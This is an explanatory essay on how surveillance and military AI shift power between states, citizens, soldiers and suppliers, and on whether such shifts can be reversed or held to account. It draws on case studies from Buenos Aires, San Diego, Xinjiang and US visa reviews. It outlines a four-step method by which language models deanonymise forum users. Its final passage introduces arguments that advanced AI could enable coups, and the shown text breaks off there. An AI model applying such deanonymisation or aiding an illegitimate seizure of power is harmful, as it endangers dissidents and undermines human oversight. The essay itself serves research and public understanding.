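# Reversibility and accountability of power shifts caused by surveillance and military AI

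## What do power shift, reversal and accountability mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets a government watch more people with fewer officials, and lets an armed force find and strike targets with fewer staff and soldiers. Rulers have always needed many people for this work, which has limited their power because clerks, analysts and soldiers cost money and sometimes refuse orders. Software that does part of the work weakens this limit. This raises the practical problems of how to undo the change if someone later wants to, and who should answer for the harm that happens in the meantime.

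Suppose a city installs face-recognition cameras in its main squares, and the police search the images for wanted people. Three years later the council bans face recognition. The cameras stay up because they also film traffic, and the images stay on a server because nobody has told anyone to erase them. How much of the change the city has undone depends on which layer of the system one looks at.

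The ban removes the legal authority. An officer who runs a face search now breaks a rule, and a defence lawyer can point that out in court. Withdrawing legal authority for a system or practice is a *formal reversal*, and it is not always final. In 2022 a Buenos Aires judge suspended a face-recognition system for catching fugitives. The appeals court upheld her decision but said the system may restart once the city meets a series of requirements, according to CELS, in *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023). CELS is an Argentine human-rights organisation and one of the two groups that brought the case.

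Surveillance equipment can stay in place after its use is suspended. In February 2020, the national data protection authority ordered Como, a town in northern Italy, to suspend its face-recognition cameras. In May the town put up more of them, switched off, for future use, according to Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy*. A city in that position needs only a favourable legal opinion to switch the system on.

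Reversing a power shift also means dealing with the data already collected. San Diego's mayor ordered his staff to shut down the city's camera-equipped streetlights in September 2020. Ubicquia, the company that ran them, cut off the police but kept the cameras recording and held the footage for five days, Vice reported in *Streetlight spy cameras have led to a massive privacy backlash*. The city had not paid its bill. A database of faces that police have already copied to other agencies would be much harder to recall than footage one company holds for five days.

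The last layer consists of the skills, habits and advantages that people gained while the system ran. Officers have learned which squares to watch and who organises the marches, and erasing the images does not make them forget. People who were watched may also have changed their habits. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 journalists, activists, pensioners and others in Buenos Aires, some of whom had cut back on protests or on what they posted online because they believed the state was watching. That is a small group with a strong interest in protest, so the interviews are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. If such habits last, past surveillance will still deter some protest and online speech after the system is switched off.

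*Practical reversal* means that the system has stopped working, its data are gone, and the balance of power it created has changed back. The imaginary city has achieved a formal reversal but very little practical reversal. It is doubtful that any real case fully meets this standard, because nobody can measure a balance of power the way one can count cameras, so it makes sense to treat practical reversal as a matter of degree. It can also be undone. Nearly three years after the San Diego shutdown, the city council approved police cameras and licence-plate readers on 500 streetlights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). Some scholars see such histories as part of a general pattern, the *ratchet effect*, in which state powers grow in emergencies and afterwards shrink only part of the way back.

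### Power over whom

A *power shift* is a lasting change in how far one party can act against another's will without the other's cooperation. A single raid or a week of curfew does not count, because it is temporary. A power shift can be good or bad. For example, police who can find a kidnapper in an hour by searching camera footage have gained power over kidnappers, which few people object to.

AI can move power in four relations:

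- Between state and citizen. Following one person through a city used to take a team of officers. With searchable footage it takes one officer at a desk, and the person followed need not cooperate or even know.
- Between a ruler and the officials or soldiers who must obey. A ruler who orders a crackdown needs people willing to carry it out, and their reluctance has sometimes stopped one. The fewer people the order needs, the less their reluctance matters.
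- Between state and state. An army that can find more targets in a day, or attack with fewer of its own soldiers at risk, can threaten a neighbour more cheaply.
- Between state and supplier. Governments buy much of this software from companies, and may then depend on them to run it, repair it or turn it off.

One system can shift power in several of these relations at once, and not always in the state's favour. The San Diego streetlights gave the police a new way to watch residents, and gave Ubicquia power over the city. Voice of San Diego, a local news outlet, reported that when a city manager asked the company to stop retaining footage, its representative answered that he would be happy to help once the city had paid for the previous fiscal year. The footage was encrypted, as a city spokeswoman pointed out, but only Ubicquia could decrypt it.

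### What the software does

*Surveillance AI* is software that automates the watching of people. Amnesty International defines a related category, mass surveillance technology, by its capacity to monitor large numbers of people and large areas "with greater precision and automation". Three functions matter most. Recognition software converts a face, a voice or a licence plate into a set of numbers and looks for the nearest match among stored sets. It produces a degree of similarity, so a person or a preset threshold has to decide what counts as a match. Record-linking software joins entries about the same person from separate databases, which can turn a toll payment, a phone number and a group photograph into an account of someone's week. Text and speech software transcribes what people say and sorts or flags it by topic, speaker or tone, which once required a human listener for every conversation.

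Such systems tend to be used for purposes beyond the one for which officials introduced them, which is called *function creep*. San Diego officials pitched the streetlights to the council in 2016 as an energy-saving programme that could dim lamps remotely and count passing cars, Voice of San Diego reported. By 2020 only the police were using them, including to identify people at Black Lives Matter protests, according to Vice. Function creep complicates reversal because a system that a council wants to withdraw may by then serve several departments, each with a reason to keep it.

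*Military AI* covers many things, from logistics to translation, but two kinds bear most directly on the use of force. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes, ranks or checks targets while a person formally decides. It gathers satellite pictures, intercepted signals and intelligence records, compares them with patterns that analysts have linked to enemy forces, and presents the results as possible targets. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes and the US military uses to combine intelligence and prepare targets. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors scan an area, its software compares what they detect with a target profile, and a match triggers the attack.

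On paper, a human decision separates the two kinds of system. How much that decision matters depends on the time and information the human has, and on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer who approves every item on a long list within seconds is deciding only formally. *International humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict, applies to both kinds of system and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions.

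### Accountability as a relation

Most official documents use "accountable" as a word of praise, meaning roughly open, fair and well run. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call that official to account. If a police chief has the virtue but there is no mechanism, the public depends on the character of whoever holds the job next.

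Accountability as a mechanism is the useful sense for judging surveillance and weapons, and the standard account of it is Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens divides this process into informing, debating and judging, with consequences attached to judging. The same elements can be regrouped as explanation, judgement and consequences.

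His narrow definition of accountability excludes publishing data, because no particular forum has to examine them, and consulting the public beforehand, because accountability concerns past conduct. He also treats control as broader than accountability. A commander who can switch off a weapon controls it, but having that ability does not oblige anyone to explain an earlier strike.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or only reporting and debate. Bovens argues that being held to account differs from supplying information because the forum could impose a sanction, even if it never does. He then softens "sanction" to "consequences", partly because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone. Including consequences seems right for the cases here, because security agencies produce many reports, and if reports alone counted, we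 would find accountability almost everywhere.

An *accountability gap* exists when harm occurs and nobody can in practice make any actor explain itself, submit to judgement and face consequences. A failure at any of these three steps is enough to create a gap.

Explanation can fail because the actor refuses to give it. When Amnesty International sent Argentina's security ministry a freedom-of-information request in 2025, the ministry only partly answered the questions on face recognition, citing national security, and did not answer those on social-media monitoring, citing the confidentiality of intelligence work. Explanation can also fail because the actor does not know the answer. The city of Buenos Aires ran proprietary software without independent audits, so it could say little about how its own system reached a match. The forum may also not know whom to ask. Bovens calls this the problem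 of many hands. So many people shape a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and the result owes much to "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by summoning the organisation as a whole, its most senior official, any one member, or each individual according to their own part. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate, but it also needs the most information. AI increases the number of people involved, adding the programmers, the people who chose the training data and the officer who set the threshold for a match, among others.

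Judgement fails when no forum has the standing, access or expertise to assess what it hears. For example, an oversight committee may learn that a system flagged 400 people but have no way to find out how many it flagged wrongly.

Public bodies can escape consequences even after a damning judgement. Auditors and ombudsmen usually have to rely on a parliament to enforce their findings. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave all public bodies immunity from criminal penalties. Britain, France and the Netherlands made an exception for local bodies, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted that central government could be criminally liable as well.

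All these are practical failures that a better institution might repair. The *responsibility gap* is the philosophical claim that, for some harms caused by autonomous machines, no person is morally to blame. The gap it describes would remain even if every institution worked.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Controlling a technology requires both knowledge of its harms and the ability to change it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, observed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people seldom have both at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

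This is because a technology's effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and fit other things around it, a point that *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes in restating the dilemma. Fitting other things around a technology also makes it hard to withdraw, which Collingridge called entrenchment. The extreme case is *lock-in*, a state of affairs that has become very unlikely to change back.

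Collingridge was less fatalistic than the dilemma suggests. Genus and Stirling point out that most of his book is about ways around it. He advised keeping several options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and choosing technologies whose failures are found quickly and cost little to correct. He also listed signs of an inflexible technology, such as long lead times, large units, high capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

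Surveillance software hardly fits that list. According to Amnesty International, Argentina's security ministry paid 33,500 dollars in October 2025 for Clearview AI, a service that searches more than 70 billion face images taken from the web. By Collingridge's measures, a government could drop such a licence immediately at almost no loss. The low price makes a ban easy to impose but also easy to undo, because the government could quickly buy another licence. Whatever keeps these systems in use must be mostly outside the software, in the cameras, the stored data and the people who have come to rely on them.

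Some critics whom Genus and Stirling discuss think the dilemma contrasts early and late too neatly, since designers and users keep reshaping a technology throughout its life. A city's camera network supports their view, because it grows contract by contract and each new tender is a chance to stop. Legislators can create such chances with a *sunset clause*, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Congress attached one to Section 702, which allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications abroad, including their exchanges with Americans. A sunset clause makes legislators decide again when more is known, though by itself it can end only the legal authority.

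Genus and Stirling add a criticism that is more relevant here, which is that Collingridge did not say how the people affected by a technology could influence decisions when others hold most of the power. This omission is serious for a dam or a power station, but it is nearly the whole problem for surveillance and weapons, because the party that would have to give up the system is usually the one it has strengthened. The system may also help that party watch or outlast its opponents.

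### Why reversal needs a forum

Collingridge thought people rarely have both knowledge of a technology's effects and the ability to change it at the same time. An effective forum can supply some of each by forcing the actor to disclose what a system does and ordering changes that the actor would not have made alone.

The Buenos Aires lawsuit shows both. The city's rules limited the system to wanted people, and the national list of them held no more than about forty thousand names. The court proceedings revealed that the city had retrieved biometric data from the national civil registry roughly ten million times, or about 250 times for every name on the list. Amnesty International reports that a technical examination found 15,459 people in the search engine who were not on the list. Without a court that could demand the records, the public would probably have had to rely on the city's account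 of how narrowly it searched. The same court then suspended the system.

But a forum that can judge one system may have no power over later purchases. In this case, the suspension still stood in 2026, but by then the city had expanded its camera network and, in November 2025, bought access to Clearview.

Reversal and accountability can also conflict. The images and search logs that threaten people's privacy are also the evidence of who searched for whom. A city that wipes its servers on the day of the ban gets closer to practical reversal but may destroy the only proof of past abuse. It makes sense for an independent body to secure the logs before the city erases the rest, which again requires a body with the power to make the city comply.

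## How does AI surveillance change the balance between a government and its people?

Buenos Aires retrieved millions of biometric records in its search for wanted people, far more than any police force could check by hand. Once a city has the cameras, the database and the software, checking one more face takes little computing time, so officials have less reason to check only the people they already suspect.

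Cost used to limit how closely a government could watch its people. Etzioni, in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that total surveillance once required huge numbers of human informants, and adds that AI now watches everyone "for pennies". This is roughly right for each additional person watched, but it understates the cost of the whole system, because cameras and networks are expensive and someone still has to act on the alerts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for people who read its output.

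The sociologist Han Zhang argues that information alone does not prevent protest, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a summary from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center. Rulers still need "street-level agents", such as local police and neighbourhood wardens, to act on what the cameras record. In the past, rulers could hardly tell whether these agents patrolled and reported. Software that logs officers' rounds would help rulers check, so surveillance can strengthen their control over officials as well as citizens.

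### Joining records and naming anonymous writers

Separate records reveal much more when combined. China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a nationwide police surveillance system, in 1998, and the central government approved it and began funding it in 2001. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how a local branch works. The police hold a database with each resident's photo, identity number, address and household members, and a separate list of people they consider a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices scan identity documents. When a petitioner on the list (someone taking a complaint to higher officials) books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

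This doesn't require AI, only an identity number that appears in every record. Even a simple list can do a lot of damage. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela put the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him into an easy-to-use program and passed it around the bureaucracy. Xu cites research showing that afterwards these voters' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

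AI adds the ability to link records that share no name or number. People who post under a pseudonym mention their job, their town or a conference they attended, and a patient investigator could often work out who they are from such details, but few people were worth the hours it took. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the software behind chatbots, can do this work. The test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the names and links were removed, a model with web search named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

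For larger databases, Lermen and colleagues built a four-step process. A model extracts clues from a person's posts, the system finds the profiles with the most similar clues, a model compares the best candidates in detail, and the system names someone only if its confidence score is high enough. When they set the required score so that 99 per cent of the guesses were right, the system linked 45 per cent of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An older matching method linked 0.1 per cent. Linking Reddit users across different film forums was much harder, with a success rate of 2.8 per cent.

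Dissidents will be harder to find than people who link their accounts to their real names, because dissidents care more about anonymity. In the main tests, every account also had a match somewhere in the database, which a police force could not count on. Suppose officers search for the writers of 10,000 anonymous accounts and only 1,000 of those writers are in the database. If wrong guesses remain as rare as in the Hacker News test, at about five per thousand accounts, the system will name roughly 450 people correctly and 45 wrongly. An analyst might accept that error rate for a list of leads, but it is far too high to justify arrests.

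A government that can order a platform to hand over account details often does not need language models to identify anonymous users. The Golden Shield already combines internet addresses with the population database to identify people who post sensitive material. De-anonymisation by language models matters most where a state cannot force the platform to hand over these details, for example when it wants to identify exiles who write on foreign sites.

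### Arresting a few instead of paying many

Under President Xi Jinping, Chinese officials can use online data to anticipate protests and act before they form, according to *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*. In Xu's theory, a successful protest needs both committed opponents and moderates who join them. A ruler who cannot tell the two apart has to keep the moderates at home by spending on things that benefit everyone, such as pensions and clinics. If surveillance makes the police likely enough to find the committed opponents, arresting them costs less, and the ruler has less reason to spend on everyone else.

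Xu tested the theory on about 3,000 Chinese counties, which control much of their own budgets. The study compares changes over time in counties that completed a surveillance system early with changes in the others, which removes the effect of fixed differences between counties. For spending, the early group was the counties in about 40 prefectures (the tier above counties) whose police won a ministry award in 2006 for completing the project's first phase. Public-security spending rose 11.6 per cent more in these counties than elsewhere, or 3.6 per cent more in a model that also accounts for the previous year's spending. Welfare spending kept growing everywhere, but by about 31 million yuan less per county in the early group.

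The next phase put street cameras into about 660 pilot counties. Xu compared these counties with others using 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, recorded in a US congressional commission's database. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than the others, an increase equal to about three-quarters of the average county's 0.13. The effect remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

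The prisoner evidence seems stronger than the spending evidence. Police forces efficient enough to win an award may have received bigger budgets anyway, and Xu has to infer that the other prefectures finished later. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing. Some of the "public goods" that grew more slowly in camera counties, such as cotton and oil crops, are an odd measure of whether a government is buying people off. But human-rights groups supply many of the prisoner records and learn of only some cases. The gap in detentions had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but cannot tell which.

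Counties with more surveillance spent more on security, so the savings Xu describes come from welfare. This also leaves citizens who never protest worse off, because the government gives them less in response to their discontent.

### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

Most of Xu's evidence concerns databases and ordinary cameras, but Beraja and colleagues studied face recognition. They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from face-recognition firms, and matched these with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter.

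It is harder to establish whether the purchases work. Places with more unrest buy more of the software, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of unrest. The economists therefore used weather, which police departments can't control. Rain or thunder affects whether people come out to protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They compared how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in prefectures with a lot of face recognition and in those with little. One standard deviation more of the software cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and buying it together with high-resolution cameras cut the effect in half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did face recognition that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought, which makes it less likely that the result is explained by better government in prefectures with more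 technology.

This is the best available evidence that face recognition suppresses protest, but it is weaker than people who cite it tend to assume. In the simplest analysis, the reduction by a quarter is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, though the result is stronger when the economists include all their controls. The purchases, unlike the weather, were also not random. Places where agencies had bought more software and cameras together had more unrest in average weather, perhaps only because restive places buy more. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the systems dampen flare-ups than that they reduce total unrest.

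The protest counts come from news reports, which may miss protests that police break up quickly. Beraja and colleagues found similar levels in separate counts from sources such as Radio Free Asia, which partly eases this concern. Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of the security contracts in Xinjiang, the most heavily policed region. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

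Suppliers also gain. A firm that won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new products were for commercial customers. Police contracts can give a firm access to government footage, and what it learns from that footage carries over to other products. Beraja and colleagues see a possible loop in which unrest prompts police contracts, the contracts help firms build better software, and that software suppresses unrest. They count product registrations, though, which are weak evidence of each product's quality.

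### Who buys the systems

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. Chinese firms made 250 of the sales and American firms made 215. Among the hundred largest economies, strong democracies averaged 2.4 deals with American firms and 1.6 with Chinese firms. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 0.8 deals with American firms and 2.2 with Chinese firms.

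The economists conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but this is true only relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. Strong democracies averaged more than twice as many deals overall, 18.2 against 8.5. After adjusting for wealth and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from a given country, but autocracies and weak democracies bought less of the other technology.

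Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but not more of other advanced technology. Established democracies showed no such pattern. This is consistent with a wish for political control, but it does not show how the buyers used the systems. The study also has prices for only about 5 per cent of the deals.

### Self-censorship

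Surveillance can also change people's behavior without anyone being arrested. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views then fell by at least a fifth, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same change.

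Penney measured behaviour, which is better than asking people whether they feel intimidated. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and nobody knows who stopped reading or whether they read about the subject elsewhere. Looking something up is also different from speaking or protesting. Traffic fell when people learned about the surveillance, which had already been going on for years.

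A government that wants both to deter people and to learn about them faces a trade-off, because a hidden surveillance system collects more honest information but deters fewer people. Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* starts from the observation that authoritarian governments largely hide their digital control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. Xu suggests that rulers can get some deterrence and some honest information by publicising a few arrests and keeping quiet about the rest.

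Fear of surveillance may also fade. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), a study of China still under review, argues that pervasive monitoring makes people follow rules by leading them to regulate themselves and watch one another. It reports that the effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of breaking a rule. If so, a government would have to keep punishing some people to keep others afraid.

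### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The system combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers carried and reverse-engineered it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app listed 36 types of people for officers to pay attention to. Officers had to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided using the front door or had little contact with their neighbours.

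According to internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called education and training centres, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. At that rate, the platform seems to have supplied names for a mass detention campaign rather than picked out a small group of organisers, so Xu's theory of targeted repression in stable dictatorships does not describe this case well.

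Many of the triggers were simple rules that an ordinary database could apply, and the platform needed a large workforce to visit homes and type in what they saw. The case therefore shows more about what a state can do with joined records, many officers and no court that will stop it than about advanced AI. Chinese officials claimed in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but even if every camp had closed, the police would still have had the files. The most detailed public evidence on the platform comes from documents and code leaked from before then, so outsiders in 2026 know much less about how it works now.

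### "Catch and Revoke" in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Visa holders are easy to pressure because they need the government's permission to stay. An official who dislikes a post can revoke a visa and start deportation without proving a crime to a jury.

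Three trade unions, with the United Auto Workers (UAW) as lead plaintiff, have gone to court to challenge the wider review of immigrants' posts. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in May, alleges that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use automated tools and AI to search for disfavoured opinions among millions of people, mainly visa holders and permanent residents. UAW has about 120,000 members in higher education. The unions say members have deleted their accounts, stayed away from union elections and given up leadership roles, and that some US citizens have stopped posting to protect foreign relatives and friends.

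The unions make these claims in a lawsuit and have an interest in showing harm, but the government's aim is not much in dispute. The unions quote a July 2025 post in which Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, wrote that officials were working continuously to find and revoke the visas of foreigners who "espouse hatred for America".

The role of AI is much less clear. At a July 2025 trial in a related case, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, a private website that lists people it accuses of hatred of Israel and Jews. Analysts working from such a list can produce many of the same cases as a language model. The announcement that software is reading everyone's posts may also deter more people than the software identifies.

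The use of visas to police opinion has also spread to new targets. In May 2025 the State Department announced restrictions on visa applicants who had worked on content moderation, which it called censorship. That December the government extended the policy to permanent residents who had worked on disinformation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. A federal judge suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 while the case continues, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*. The order applies to the researchers' case and does not settle the unions' challenge. People in Xinjiang have had no comparable way to make the police justify their platform.

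### Does surveillance keep rulers in power?

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may mislead autocrats rather than make them secure. A ruler needs to know what people want and what is going wrong, but people who fear punishment hide their views, and officials who fear blame report good news. Software trained on this material learns from false information. If its output wrongly suggests that a province is content, the ruler may continue a policy that people there hate but are afraid to criticize. Democracies have their own problems with AI, but elections and a free press give their leaders some information that the leaders do not control.

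Xu sees digital surveillance as a solution to the ruler's ignorance, but concedes that more preventive repression might teach people to hide their views, which would make the ignorance worse in the long run. This concern applies more strongly to software that measures public opinion than to software that locates a known opponent. People can praise the government online without meaning it, but it is much harder to fake a face at a train station or a record of whom one meets. A ruler could therefore become very good at finding dissidents without knowing why there are so many.

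Heavy policing does not guarantee a government's security, as Syria shows. Bashar al-Assad had several competing intelligence agencies, which ran informers and tortured prisoners on a huge scale, and Xu lists Syria among regimes that spied on citizens with digital tools. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west, and many army units abandoned their positions. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December. By 8 December, the rebels were in Damascus and he had fled to Russia.

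The rebels had built up their forces in territory the government did not control, where its police could not arrest them. Assad's foreign backers were also weaker than before, since Russia was fighting in Ukraine and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had suffered heavy losses against Israel. Surveillance can stop people from organising against a government without making anyone willing to defend it. With better surveillance, Assad might have learned that his soldiers would not fight, but he would still have had to pay them and give them a reason to.

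Syria is weak evidence about AI, though, because its agencies relied mostly on informers, files and phone taps. One collapse also cannot show how often surveillance had saved the regime before. A ruler with modern systems might detect a conspiracy among officers sooner, or need fewer officers. The Chinese studies count protests, arrests and budgets under a government that has stayed in power, so they cannot show how the same systems would perform once the police and soldiers stop obeying.

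## How does military AI change who can use force?

Bashar al-Assad lost Damascus in 2024 after many of his soldiers stopped fighting. Military AI could make a ruler less dependent on soldiers' willingness to fight. It also speeds up strikes, keeps the attacker's troops out of danger, and brings precise weapons within reach of poorer states and armed groups. Some of these changes strengthen the people who already command armies, while others help their opponents.

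### Mass armies and the vote

A ruler who needs millions of soldiers may have to offer them something in return. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that when European states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites began to provide public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity, so that people would accept having to fight (working paper abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). Ticchi and Vindigni add in *War and endogenous democracy* (2008) that conscripts are only useful if they are willing to make an effort, which depends on what the state offers them. If these economists are right, a technology that reduces the need for soldiers also weakens ordinary people's bargaining position.

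The best data on army size come from *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012), which covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It analyses 443 cases, each a year in which one of these powers was at war. Before the railway, armies lived largely off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. France first made significant use of railways in war in 1859, and wartime armies after that date were on average two million men larger. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent.

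The trend reversed after 1970, when modern cruise missiles were becoming practical. The share of people under arms fell by about two percentage points, roughly back to its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues think armies had less use for huge numbers of men once they could deliver explosives precisely from far away. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, had no detectable effect on the share under arms across the great powers.

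The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the states that acquired cruise missiles were also acquiring many other weapons, including nuclear ones. The two world wars also account for most of the huge armies in the data. More importantly for the argument about rights, the study tests whether technology changed the size of armies, not whether large armies forced rulers to share power.

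Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested that link. They studied countries where some men still lacked the vote, from 1817 to about 2000, and counted 47 times that a country extended it to more social classes. In a country without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. For example, Canada needed conscripts for the First World War in 1917 and gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

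Rulers might have made these concessions in return for military service, or because they feared large numbers of armed men. If they had been afraid, conscription should also have led to wider democratic reforms, especially just after wars, when the soldiers came home. Ingesson and colleagues found no such effect, so the first explanation seems better. But 47 extensions are not many, and the wartime figure probably depends on a few countries.

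It is also unclear whether smaller armies lead states to withdraw rights. Armies have shrunk since the 1970s, yet the established democracies did not take the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, two years before it stopped drafting soldiers. Once people have a right, courts, parties and habit help protect it, whatever the original reason for granting it. The mass-army argument therefore gives more reason to worry about people who still lack rights, and about demands for new ones, than about the sudden loss of existing rights.

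### Soldiers who refuse orders

Unarmed protesters also have power over a government because soldiers may refuse to shoot them. For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 with goals such as overthrowing a government or ending a foreign occupation. They recorded a defection only when the security forces' obedience broke down on a large scale. They describe nonviolent campaigns with defections as 46 times more likely to succeed than those without. Defections made no clear difference to violent campaigns.

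The figure of 46 applies to the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not the probability. If a campaign must either succeed or fail, and has a 30 per cent chance of success without defections, multiplying its odds by 46 raises that chance to about 95 per cent, a little more than three times as high. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a later book by the same two researchers, reports a 60 per cent increase in the probability of success, according to E-IR's review.

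These figures do not show how much the defections contributed to the victories. Soldiers often wait to see who is winning, so a campaign that is about to succeed may attract defectors who make little difference to the result. The data do not record the order of events well enough to distinguish these defections from ones that helped cause a victory, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design cannot establish causation. They also worry that the data overrepresent successful campaigns, because movements that a government crushes at the start rarely get into the historical record. Defections are not always necessary, since they occurred in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

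Still, the army's choice seems to have been decisive in some cases. *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (Tófalvi 2013) notes that during the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010, the armed forces of Egypt and Tunisia backed popular demands and forced the rulers out, while most of the forces in Syria and Bahrain supported the regime and left its opponents nearly helpless.

Soldiers can also refuse in milder ways than changing sides. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support from it. Desertion and switching sides are more common when the opposition is violent. Shirking is the easiest kind of disobedience and the hardest to punish. Autonomous weapons remove the people who could shirk, such as a soldier who fires over people's heads or a drone pilot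 who falsely reports that the target has already left.

Military robots still need people to program, launch, refuel and repair them. Suppose a ruler replaces 50,000 conscripts with a robotic force that needs 500 technicians. He can pay the technicians far better than he paid the conscripts, watch them more closely and recruit them from families he trusts. But each technician has more power than a conscript had, and the whole force may stop working if fifty of them walk out. There seems to be no documented case of a government putting down an uprising with autonomous weapons, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Based on the evidence on defections, I think a ruler would gain from the exchange, because a few hundred specialists are easier to keep loyal than a large army drawn from the same population as the protesters.

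### Could AI make a coup easier?

People who want to seize power illegally also need others to follow them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need even in established democracies. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say the AI of 2025 fell far short of this. They describe three ways advanced AI could help someone take over a country.

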